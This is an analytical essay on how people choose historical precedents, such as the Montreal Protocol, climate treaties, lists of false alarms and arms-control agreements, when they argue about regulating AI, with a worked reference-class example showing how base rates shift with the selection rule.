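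People also commonly choose a precedent because it supports a view they already hold. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* observes that political actors often invoke historical lessons to sell policies they favour for other reasons, and sometimes rewrite the history to fit. Schuman and Corning studied a poll that asked Americans whether Vietnam or the Second World War was the better analogy for the war in Iraq. In it, 84 per cent of Democrats but only 41 per cent of Republicans chose Vietnam. Some respondents may have formed their view of the war from the analogy, but it is hard to believe that the parties differed this much by chance in which analogy they found more accurate.

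These studies are about war and foreign policy, and none tested precedents for AI. Still, they make it unlikely that most advocates or sceptics choose their examples by carefully comparing cases. Blair and colleagues quote the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote in 1976 that decision-makers "do not examine a variety of analogies" before choosing one. If Khong is also right, an advocate who has repeated the ozone story for years may have become too optimistic about treaties without meaning to mislead anyone.

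### Can advocates leave the other side to their opponents?

Campaigners have a reasonable defence for citing only the precedents that help their case. In court, each lawyer presents the best case for one side, and the judge hears both. Public debate can work the same way, with some people collecting reasons to act on AI, others collecting reasons to wait, and each side having a strong incentive to find the other's mistakes. A campaigner who had to list every failed treaty in a thirty-second interview would also have no time left to make an argument.

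One reader showed that this can work by reminding the red lines campaigners that the Soviet Union had cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. The exchange also helped the campaigners, because they could explain why they had stressed verification.

Debate corrects biased selection less well than the comparison with a court suggests, however. Suppose an advocate searches the 20 cases for a success and an opponent searches them for a failure. If half of all attempts succeed, each side is practically certain to find an example. If only a tenth succeed, the opponent is still certain to find one, and the advocate has an 88 per cent chance. Hearing from both sides therefore favours the 50 per cent hypothesis by 1.14 to 1, the same ratio as the advocate's example alone, so the listener learns almost nothing about the odds of success. To learn more, the listener would need the two sides to keep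 citing cases until they had covered most of the pool, or someone to choose the cases by a rule that ignored their outcomes.

The defence is also weaker when the audience hears only one side, as podcast listeners often do, or doesn't realise that the speaker has taken a side. PauseAI's aims are well known, but the head of an AI company who calls for regulation can sound like a neutral expert even though his company has a good deal at stake. The suspicious readers on Slashdot were right to ask what Hassabis stood to gain, though they may have been wrong about him.

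Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who knows of a binding precedent directly against the client's position must tell the court about it if the other side hasn't. A modest rule of this kind for AI debates would let advocates choose their own examples, but would require anyone forecasting whether governments will agree on AI to mention both the ozone and the climate negotiations.

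### Failed predictions of doom

Sceptics of AI risk often say that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. The same two questions apply to these sceptics: would they have cited a prediction if it had come true, and do they mention warnings that proved correct?

Predictions of human extinction are an unusual case, because a list of them can't contain a correct one while anybody is alive to read it. Philosophers disagree about how much we can infer about the risk from humanity's survival so far. At the very least, the failure of every past prediction is weaker evidence against new ones than it would be if a correct one could have appeared on the list.

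Predictions of lesser disasters can come true, so their record is more useful. But a sceptic who looks through 20 warnings for a false alarm has an 88 per cent chance of finding one even if only a tenth of warnings are false. One false alarm therefore shows that experts can be wrong about catastrophe, but it is weak evidence of how often they are. Leaving out Molina and Rowland, who correctly warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, would also be unfair.

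An argument on the forum LessWrong in 2010 shows how such exchanges can get stuck. A user called taw grouped the belief that AI would transform the world with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, and gave that class a success rate of zero. Taw named both a class and a rate, which most advocates don't do, but others could choose a different class. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, has compared advanced AI with the arrival of farming and of industry, both of which did transform the world.

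Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to taw that past cases are a good guide when the new one closely resembles them, as when students estimate how long an assignment will take. For something as new as advanced AI, he thought, each side could pick the class of past cases it liked best and refuse to discuss the matter further. Forum writers call this "reference class tennis" because each side keeps answering the other with a new class. Yudkowsky had a point, but his argument also suits anyone who wants to avoid a discouraging record. An advocate who dismisses failed predictions because AI is unprecedented can't then cite the Montreal Protocol as a forecast of how governments will respond to AI.

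In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo attributed part of the problem to vocabulary. Psychologists had found good evidence that people predict better when they take an "outside view", which originally meant checking how often similar things had happened before. Forum users had since stretched the phrase to cover extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and even distrusting ideas that sound strange. Kokotajlo thought the shared name gave these methods undeserved credibility, and proposed that people drop the phrase and name the method they were using. He also noted that people sometimes describe an analogy as reference class forecasting, which should draw on more cases that resemble each other more closely.

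Under that rule, an advocate who cites the ozone treaty and a sceptic who cites one failed prophecy would both have to call their argument an analogy with one case. Anyone who wants to claim more would need to list several cases and explain how they chose them. Several people have compiled lists of past alarms, some to show that warnings are usually wrong and others to show that ignoring them is dangerous.

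## Lists of past warnings and treaties that reach opposite verdicts

Two lists of past warnings can reach opposite verdicts, even though a long list looks fairer than one or two stories. In *The Global Warming Alarm*, Green (2011) examined 26 past environmental alarms and concluded that none of the forecasts behind them had been accurate. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains 14 case studies of hazards, such as asbestos, radiation and overfishing, in which governments were slow to act on good warnings. Both lists include the damage that CFCs did to the ozone layer.

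### Right, heeded and effective

People who compile such lists may be asking whether the warning was right, whether governments acted on it, or whether the action worked. A reader who knows the answer to one of these questions can infer little about the others.

In 1976, for example, American health officials feared that a new strain of swine flu would cause an epidemic like that of 1918. The government paid for a national programme that vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. In 1998 a small British study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. That warning was wrong too, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

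| | Governments acted fairly promptly | Governments acted late or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| **The warning was right** | American ban on CFCs in most spray cans | Asbestos, leaded petrol, climate change |
| **The warning was wrong** | Swine flu vaccination in 1976 | MMR vaccine and autism |

The European Environment Agency took its cases from the top right of this table. Green thought most of the 26 alarms belonged in the bottom left. Finding out how often warnings prove right would require counting the cases in all four boxes.

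The third question arises only where governments acted. Saying that a rule worked can mean that it reduced the harm it targeted or that its benefits exceeded its costs, and a rule can do the first without the second.

### Twenty-six alarms, none of them judged correct

Green conducted the study with J. Scott Armstrong, who co-founded two forecasting journals. They wanted to predict the outcome of the alarm over global warming, so they searched the literature and asked experts for similar situations. They received 71 proposals and kept 26. To qualify, an alarm had to rest on forecasts of human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the physical environment. Experts, politicians and the media also had to have backed it, and it had to include calls for strong action.

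Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011), in *Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*, explained the scoring to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Green and Armstrong scored the alarms independently, giving a forecast +1 if it proved accurate, 0 if the predicted effect was minor or absent, and −1 if the opposite happened. No forecast received +1. Governments intervened in 23 cases, and Green and Armstrong judged the intervention harmful in 20 and effective in none.

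They called these findings preliminary and had published short descriptions of only nine alarms. They still recommended that the government stop funding climate research.

Three years later, Green and Armstrong (2014), in *Forecasting global climate change*, briefly described all 26 and concluded that nobody needed to worry about climate change. They also used a separate model, which assumed no trend, to forecast that world temperatures would stay within half a degree of the 2013 average for the rest of the century. In the satellite record they chose for checking this forecast, 2024 was already more than half a degree warmer than 2013.

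Green and Armstrong, to their credit, did not make an alarm's outcome part of their rule for including it. The main problem is that they scored correct warnings on the list as wrong.

Ozone is the clearest example. They dated the alarm to 1985, eleven years after Molina and Rowland's hypothesis, and said it was speculation that CFCs were depleting the layer. They objected that the sea gives off 400 times as much chlorine as CFC production did at its peak. But rain washes sea salt out of the air long before it could reach the ozone layer, and it does not wash out CFCs.

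They also wrote that there was no scientific evidence that lead in car exhaust caused harm in practice. But people's blood lead levels fell as countries removed lead from petrol, and even low doses can damage children's brains.

In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) liked Green and Armstrong's general approach but disputed many of their scores. He checked the two cases he knew something about. Green and Armstrong had given the warning about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, a score of −1, which taken literally means that radon in the home saves lives. They gave the same score to the warning that electrical wiring causes cancer, but Gelman would have given it 0 because the wiring seems to have no effect. He also doubted that such limited risks resembled global warming at all.

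A warning that people act on is especially easy to misjudge. Scientists who predicted more skin cancer from CFCs were describing what would happen if production continued. The Montreal Protocol prevented much of the harm, so anyone who simply compares the prediction with later events may conclude that the scientists exaggerated. A fair test requires estimating what would have happened without the treaty.

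The figure of 20 harmful interventions adds less evidence than it seems to, because it depends on which warnings were judged false. Someone who wrongly decides that a danger was imaginary will also see the money spent on preventing it as wasted, even if the action worked.

Some of the 26 alarms were certainly false. The biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and researchers found no link between a mercury preservative in vaccines and autism. But three of the 26 are about population outrunning food or other resources, and two are about the ozone layer, so the list contains fewer than 26 independent cases.

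### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The editors knew that the histories in the European Environment Agency's first volume were one-sided. They invited industry representatives to send examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added new case studies and tried to fill the gap.

For their chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases that somebody had already called a false alarm. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases, most of them from a few books and reports.

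They then counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. They took that phrase from a climate science scale, where it means at least 67 per cent. Where possible, they relied on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

Their list of cases breaks down as follows.

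| Classification | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone depletion, global warming, acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified crops |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
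| False alarm that led to regulation | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Only 4 of the 88 cases were false alarms by this definition, even though the cases came largely from people who were trying to show that governments overreact.

But the share of false alarms depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. Excluding the three categories that are harder to interpret leaves 64 cases. Of these, 4 (6 per cent) would be false alarms if every undecided risk turned out to be real, and 36 (56 per cent) would be if none did. Hansen and Tickner required good evidence of safety before they called an alarm false, which is a sensible rule for a regulator but keeps the number of false alarms low.

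They also left out the 11 alarms that led to no regulation, although some of those warnings were plainly wrong. Their figure of four therefore includes only false alarms that regulators demonstrably acted on, so it doesn't show how often warnings are false, which is what most people would want to learn from it.

Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox debated the classification with Hansen and colleagues in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2007.

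Their most quotable conclusion is that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with true warnings that governments neglected. The evidence for this comparison is weak. The examples of neglected warnings came from the European Environment Agency, whose editors chose topics with the help of its scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy devoted to environmental and occupational health. Nine of the ten chapters on health hazards in the second volume are about neglected warnings because the editors were looking for such cases, which is another instance of selection on the outcome.

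Ozone and climate change both count as true warnings in these volumes. The first has a chapter on ozone by Joseph Farman, who co-discovered the ozone hole, and the second has a chapter on climate change. In the preface to the first, the European Environment Agency dates the signal for action on CFCs to 1974 and expects thousands of extra skin cancers over the following fifty years. The volume therefore presents ozone as an example of acting too late, while AI risk advocates cite it as proof that the world can act in time.

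### The same hazards, judged twice

At least ten hazards appear in some form among both Green and Armstrong's 26 alarms and Hansen and Tickner's 88, so the two lists do not simply cover different cases.

| Hazard | Green and Armstrong | Hansen and Tickner |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs and the ozone layer | Wrong | Real risk |
| Acid rain | Wrong | Real risk |
| Asbestos | Wrong | Real risk in schools |
| DDT, an insecticide | Wrong | Real risk |
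| Second-hand smoke | Wrong | Real risk of lung cancer |
| Radon in homes | Wrong | Real risk |
| Mercury in fish | Wrong | Real risk |
| Electromagnetic fields | Wrong | Undecided |
| Mad cow disease | Wrong | Undecided |
| Fluoride in water | Wrong | No regulation followed |

On acid rain, they even relied on the same American research programme. Green and Armstrong reported that it had found little environmental damage and no harm to people. Hansen and Tickner cited its 1996 assessment, which found no known damage to most forests but concluded that acid rain had harmed some very sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir. These descriptions are similar, but Green and Armstrong asked whether the damage was as bad as people had feared, while Hansen and Tickner asked whether there was any, and each pair had to reduce the answer to yes or no.

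Counting as correct the seven warnings that Hansen and Tickner consider real, plus the one about leaded petrol, would give Green and Armstrong's list 8 correct warnings out of 26, or 31 per cent. Most of the other 18 could still be false or exaggerated, so a sceptic could fairly cite the list as evidence that environmental alarms often go too far, but not that they always do.

Neither study deals well with warnings about probabilities. The swine flu officials had reasons for their fear. They believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and in 1957 much of the vaccine had come too late. If ten experts each warn of an independent disaster that has a 10 per cent chance of happening, there is about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the disasters will happen. Someone who scored the warnings afterwards would then count ten false alarms, although every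 expert had judged the risk correctly. This matters for AI because many people who call for precautions think a catastrophe is possible but not likely.

### How often treaties work

Treaties also get opposite verdicts. In the largest review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve these results.

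The ozone and climate agreements are both environmental treaties, a group with disappointing results on average. But the Montreal Protocol had a trade ban and Kyoto had only weak penalties, so the finding about enforcement fits the difference between the two cases better than the group average does.

An average of this kind leaves out most treaties, because researchers have measured the effects of very few of the more than 250,000 that governments have signed. A common method compares countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not, but this stops working once every country has joined, as with the Montreal Protocol.

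Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues were more encouraging in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002). They compared 14 regimes (sets of international rules and the bodies that run them), most of them environmental. They judged how much each had improved matters and how close it had come to the best achievable result. They rated the ozone regime effective, along with the one that ended the dumping of low-level radioactive waste at sea. Europe's agreement on air pollution had mixed results, and the International Whaling Commission and a plan to clean up the Mediterranean were among the failures. Climate change is not one of the 14, and the Kyoto Protocol had not yet taken effect when the book came out.

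They also rated the difficulty of each problem, calling it "benign" if countries mainly needed to coordinate and "malign" if their interests clashed, as in a prisoners' dilemma. Regimes did worse on malign problems, particularly when the problem was also poorly understood. Even so, regimes did better overall than the team had expected from the theory.

The two works disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they used different standards. Hoffman and colleagues looked for a measurable effect of the kind governments had intended, while Miles and colleagues gave credit for partial improvement and relied on detailed case studies. Their book covers only 14 regimes, more than half of them about the sea, so it can't supply a reliable success rate, but it does show why a single rate could mislead.

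Suppose treaties succeed on 8 of 10 easy problems and 2 of 10 hard ones. The overall success rate is 50 per cent, which is too low for an easy problem and too high for a hard one. If a researcher studied 15 easy problems and 5 hard ones instead, the overall rate would be 65 per cent, even though the rate for each type stayed the same.

Both works also start from agreements that governments had already reached and leave out negotiations that collapsed before anyone signed, so neither can show how likely governments are to agree on AI. They assess whether the agreed action worked. Hoffman's title therefore doesn't support a sceptic who quotes it to argue that countries will never sign an AI treaty.

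### Technologies that people held back

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now works at Microsoft, asked in *The Coming Wave* (2023) whether humanity had ever rejected a new technology. He looked mostly at general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy, such as printing and electricity. The Ottoman Empire had no official printing press until 1727, Japan shut out most foreign influence for more than two centuries, and imperial China turned away British manufactures. All three eventually gave in, and Suleyman concluded that technologies spread by default.

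In a reply, a researcher who had taken part in AI protests drew the opposite lesson, partly from the same history. The researcher argued that if a society can hold back a technology for two centuries, restraint can last long enough to matter, even if it eventually fails.

The reply also used different cases. A technology qualified if its development had causes similar to AI's, such as powerful companies or rivalry between states, if people wanted to restrain it for similar reasons, and if it had faced protests or public campaigns. The six that qualified were nuclear weapons, nuclear power, fossil fuels, CFCs, genetically modified crops, and experiments in cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere.

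For each case, the researcher estimated how much the protests raised the chance of a particular restriction, and the results for ozone and climate change are surprising.

| Restriction | Estimated effect of protests, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |
| European halt to approvals of modified crops in the late 1990s | 30–50 |
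| Changes to British climate policy in 2019 | 40–70 |

Climate campaigners score much higher than ozone campaigners in these estimates, although ozone policy has been far more successful. The estimates measure how much protesters influenced one decision, and a government can respond to protesters without solving the problem. Fossil fuels are an odd example of a technology the world has rejected, since emissions were at or near a record in 2025.

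The numbers are also rough, because the researcher spent only a few hours on each case. An early version calculated the effect as 100 per cent minus the chance that the restriction would have happened anyway. A reader pointed out that a restriction need not have been certain just because it happened. If protests raise the chance of a ban from 60 to 70 per cent and the ban then passes, their effect was 10 percentage points, but the early formula gives 40.

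AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a similar project on "resisted technological temptations", which are technologies that people abandoned, avoided or developed more slowly even though somebody had strong reasons to pursue them. Its first detailed studies, published in 2023, covered nuclear power, geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate) and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The group estimated that hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars were at stake in these cases, though it was unclear how much any one company or country could have captured. None of the three studies is about ozone, and climate change appears only as the reason for geoengineering.

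Both lists include only cases where restraint had at least some success so, like PauseAI's list of treaties, they support only the claim that restraint is possible. They also leave open whether the restraint was wise. Many people who worry about AI think the opponents of nuclear power and modified crops were mistaken, and challenge trials might have saved lives by speeding up vaccines. If so, these cases show that the public can stop a technology for poor reasons as well as good ones.

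### What each list can be cited for

The table sets the lists side by side, with the question that each can help to answer.

| List | How cases got on to it | Question it bears on | Ozone | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Armstrong | 26 alarms with expert, political and media backing | Was the warning right? | False alarm | The case to be predicted |
| European Environment Agency, both volumes | Editors chose mainly neglected warnings | Did governments act? | Right, heeded late | Right, heeded late |
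| Hansen and Tickner | 88 cases that critics had called false alarms | Was regulation needed? | Real risk | Real risk |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 224 studies that measured treaties' effects | Did the action work? | No separate verdict | No separate verdict |
| Miles and colleagues | 14 existing regimes | Did the action work? | Effective | Not included |
| Reply to Suleyman | Six technologies that met with protest | Did protesters influence governments? | A little | A good deal, in Britain |
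| AI Impacts | Valuable technologies that people held back | Can people refuse a technology? | Not included | Only through geoengineering |

These lists are easy to misuse as evidence about new warnings. The editors of the European Environment Agency's histories picked hazards that had already proved real, so the histories can't show that a new warning about AI is probably right. In 2011, Armstrong and colleagues used a list of alarms they had judged false to predict that action on global warming would do harm.

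None of these lists was made by choosing warnings without regard to how they turned out and then checking the outcomes. The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), where he used later evidence to judge public warnings from 1948 to 1971 about the health risks of technology. His period ends three years before Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs.

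## A principled choice of precedents, worked through for AI

The fairest way to choose precedents is to write down a selection rule before looking at how the cases ended. Nobody seems to have done this for an AI treaty. But transport planners do something similar when they estimate what a railway will cost, and researchers have tried a related method on strikes, takeovers and border disputes.

### The outside view

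In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a new course for Israeli high schools. Each member guessed how long it would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. He rated his own team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the course.

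The team had taken what Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called an inside view, planning from the details of their own project, when they needed an outside view. The expert had known the discouraging record all along, but he hadn't thought to use it for his own guess.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes an experiment in which a reminder about entrance scores reduced new college students' overconfidence. One group expected, on average, to do better than 84 per cent of their classmates. A second group first reported their own entrance scores and estimated their classmates', and their expectations were 20 per cent lower.

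Reference class forecasting is Flyvbjerg's procedure for applying the outside view to public works. The planner picks a class of finished projects, large enough for statistics but similar enough to compare, then works out the distribution of their cost overruns and places the new project in it. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi calculated from past railways that planners should add 40 per cent to the estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 per cent for an 80 per cent chance.

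The British government adopted the method in 2004, and a planned tram line in Edinburgh was the first project to use it. The line's promoters expected a basic cost of £255 million and had added 25 per cent for surprises, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the railway figures and estimated that the project would need a budget of £357 million to have an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million to have an 80 per cent chance. It warned that both figures were probably too low because the plans were at an early stage. In 2014 Edinburgh opened a single line, on a different and shorter route than originally planned, for £776 million.

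The final step in reference class forecasting, according to *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), is to judge whether the project is more or less risky than its class. But Flyvbjerg would let planners use a smaller allowance only if they had evidence that they were better at estimating than their predecessors. Someone who finds that treaties usually fail but thinks AI will be an exception should have to meet the same standard.

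Flyvbjerg admits that finding a reference class is harder for an unfamiliar technology, and that past cases may not predict an outcome more extreme than any of them. The method also does little for people who don't want an accurate answer. City officials competing for the same railway money have good reason to understate costs, and he thinks only independent review and penalties would stop them. Campaigners and AI companies compete for attention and favourable laws, so they may not want an honest count of past cases much more than those officials do.

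### A test of structured analogies

Flyvbjerg had 172 finished road projects to compare, but far fewer than 172 treaties resemble one on AI. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a method for cases where experts can think of only a few comparisons.

Green and Armstrong suspected that people stop searching for analogies when they find one that supports their forecast. Their 2004 working paper gives the example of an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved it after comparing Eastport with only one other port, Milford Haven in Wales, which had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

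With structured analogies, experts list as many similar cases as they can and describe how each resembles and differs from the new case. They rate each case's similarity from 0 to 10 and match its ending to one of a list of possible outcomes. An administrator then derives the forecast by a rule fixed in advance, which in this test was to use the outcome of the case the expert had rated most similar.

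Green and Armstrong sent experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised where necessary. In one, artists had occupied a gallery to demand money from their government. In another, a country was threatening to bomb its neighbour's new dam. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes, and some experts picked one without any structured method.

| Basis of the forecast | Share correct |
|---|---|
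| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, experts with only one analogy | 38% |
| Structured analogies, experts with two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, and first-hand experience of the closest | 60% |

The rule was also more accurate than the experts' own reading of their analogies. In 22 cases an expert predicted something that their analogies did not imply. These predictions were right 25 per cent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time. Long experience in conflict management didn't improve the forecasts, nor did discussing the problem with other people.

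This evidence is encouraging but thin. None of the eight conflicts was about restricting a technology, and the 60 per cent figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Experts who could think of several analogies may have known more to begin with.

Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2015), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events*, found a smaller benefit from structured analogies, which improved accuracy by an average of 8.4 per cent over unaided judgement. The gain was 22.3 per cent with the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately over several rounds and see a summary of each other's answers, and 40.6 per cent in groups that discussed the problem. Structure probably helps, but having experts work alone may be a mistake.

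A good procedure won't make a forecast reliable if its facts are wrong. Green and Armstrong used structured analogies for their list of 26 environmental alarms, and still wrongly scored the warning about CFCs as false. First-hand knowledge should help prevent such errors, but few people who now cite the Montreal Protocol were involved in the negotiations.

### Six steps

These methods suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to forecast from precedents.

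1. Fix the question. "Will the world act on AI?" is too vague, because almost any outcome could count as a yes. The question should name who has to do what, and by when.
2. Name the features that should drive the outcome, and give a reason for each. This makes it harder to discover afterwards that the important feature is whichever one suits the argument.
3. Set the rule for including cases before looking at how they ended.
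4. Code the cases blind where possible. One person can describe each case up to the moment of decision, and another can rate its features without knowing what happened next. Green and Armstrong threw out eight responses because the expert had recognised the conflict.
5. Report the whole class, including the awkward cases.
6. Change the rule in reasonable ways and see whether the answer holds.

Readers can judge how far to trust the result only from the last step. A base rate is useful if it moves from 20 to 25 per cent under a different rule, but a move from 10 to 60 per cent would mean that it mostly reflects the choice of rule.

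### Ten cases

Suppose the question is whether the major states will agree on binding limits on a valuable technology before it does large-scale harm. Five features seem likely to matter.

The number of producers matters because a few are easier to bring together and monitor than many. Substitutes make stopping easier. Profit or military advantage from continuing gives companies a reason to resist and states a reason to stay out of an agreement. Verification matters because few governments will hold back if a rival can secretly continue. Visible harm creates public demand for action, but action taken at that point may be too late to count as early.

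A case qualifies if companies or states valued the technology, if people wanted limits because of a danger to the public, and if governments or scientists from several countries took up the problem. Ideally, a researcher would search treaty records and scientific archives for every such case. The ten below are just well-known cases, which skews the sample, and anyone who codes them already knows how they ended. They illustrate the method but do not provide an estimate worth quoting.

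The dates are those of the main decision, and the features are coded as they stood at that time.

| Case | Few producers? | Affordable substitute? | Gain from carrying on | Easy to verify? | Visible harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987 | Yes | Within reach | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Fossil fuels, 1997 | No | No | High | Yes | Little |
| Leaded petrol, 1970s | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Disputed |
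| DDT, 2001 | Yes | Yes, for farming | Low | Partly | Yes |
| Sulphur from coal (acid rain), 1985 | No | Partly | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, 1963 | Yes | Underground tests | High | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | No | Nuclear weapons | Low | No | Little |
| Human cloning, 2005 | No | Other fertility treatment | Low | No | No |
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms), 1975 | No | Partly | High | No | No |
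| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Other weapons | Low | No | Little |

Several entries are debatable. For instance, farmers in most countries had stopped using DDT long before 2001, so by then its makers had little left to lose. Someone coding the case as of 1960 would have to rate the gain as high.

The outcomes belong in a separate table, because a coder should settle the features first.

| Case | What governments or scientists did | Binding limits on most leading producers? | Before large harm? |
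|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Agreed the Montreal Protocol | Yes | For people, yes; for the ozone layer, no |
| Fossil fuels | Agreed the Kyoto Protocol, which never bound the United States or developing countries | No | No |
| Leaded petrol | Acted country by country until Algeria, the last, stopped selling it in 2021 | No | No |
| DDT | Agreed the Stockholm Convention, which allows it only for controlling disease | Yes | No |
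| Sulphur from coal | Agreed a protocol that the United States and Britain did not join | No | No |
| Nuclear tests | Agreed a ban between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, while France and later China tested in the atmosphere | Yes | No, fallout had spread worldwide |
| Biological weapons | Agreed a convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke | On paper | Yes, apart from Japan's wartime attacks on China |
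| Human cloning | Passed a UN declaration with no binding force | No | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Paused some experiments voluntarily, then worked under national guidelines | No | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | Agreed a protocol to a weapons convention | Yes | Yes |

Researchers who write about AI also disagree about some of these cases. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) includes biological weapons among the successful examples of arms control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning, because governments have failed for decades to agree on a formal way to verify compliance. Both assessments are right, because the first concerns the ban and the second concerns its enforcement.

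The blinding laser protocol is the clearest success. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites it as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology before anyone has it. The draft contrasts it with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits a threat that already exists. The laser protocol fits the question better than the ozone treaty does, but armies had plenty of other weapons and gave up very little.

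### How the answer changes with the rule

By a moderate standard, a case succeeds if most leading producers accepted binding limits before most of the harm to people occurred. Three of the ten cases, CFCs, biological weapons and blinding lasers, meet this standard.

A stricter judge might accept only the ban on blinding lasers, on the grounds that the ozone hole was already large-scale harm and that the Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention. A more generous judge might accept restraint that no law required, and would add human cloning and recombinant DNA to the original three.

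The choice of cases matters as much as the standard. An advocate who sees AI mainly as a business might look only at technologies that companies profited from or expected to profit from, namely CFCs, fossil fuels, leaded petrol, DDT, coal power and recombinant DNA. Someone who sees AI mainly as a source of military power would choose nuclear tests, biological weapons and blinding lasers.

| Cases included | Strict standard | Middling standard | Generous standard |
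|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1 of 10 (10%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Six commercial technologies | 0 of 6 (0%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Three military technologies | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

So the base rate can be anything from zero to two-thirds, depending on the standard, and a speaker could plausibly defend either end. The rate varies somewhat less for the commercial cases, where it is at most one in three on any of the standards. But six cases are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. For one success in six, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from below 1 per cent to 64 per cent.

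On the middling standard, ozone is the only success among the six commercial cases. The success rate is 50 per cent for ozone and climate change alone, 17 per cent for all six cases, and zero for the five without ozone. The Montreal Protocol is a real achievement, but it looks like an exception in this group.

Leaded petrol may not belong in the comparison. Much of the lead from car exhausts settles near the road, so a country could protect its own children without waiting for other countries to act. The lack of a global treaty may mean that governments didn't need one. Without leaded petrol, the commercial rate on the middling standard is one in five.

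It would also be a mistake to include only cases in which little harm was visible when governments made their decision, even though such cases resemble AI, which has not yet caused a catastrophe. This rule would leave out most of the late agreements. Since acting before the harm is half of what counts as success, that would mean selecting partly on the outcome.

The gain from carrying on matches the outcomes most closely. All three successes on the middling standard are among the five cases, out of ten, with a low gain. If gain made no difference, this would happen by chance one time in twelve. Someone might reasonably recode nuclear tests as low gain, because generals could still test underground, which would raise that chance to one in six. The pattern is suggestive and fits Sunstein's argument that perceived national interest decided the fate of the ozone and climate treaties. The two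 military agreements that met the standard had no formal verification system, so states will sometimes sign a ban they can't check, at least when they expect to lose little by it.

### Where AI fits

In September 2024, on the anniversary of the Montreal Protocol, Dlal praised the treaty on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader objected that ozone was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because a few factories made the chemicals and substitutes were simple to adopt. This reader thought people were wrong to treat it as an encouraging reference class for AI. Another reader argued that AI is concentrated too, and that pausing the most advanced models for a while would not be that hard because a handful of companies, all in one country, had them.

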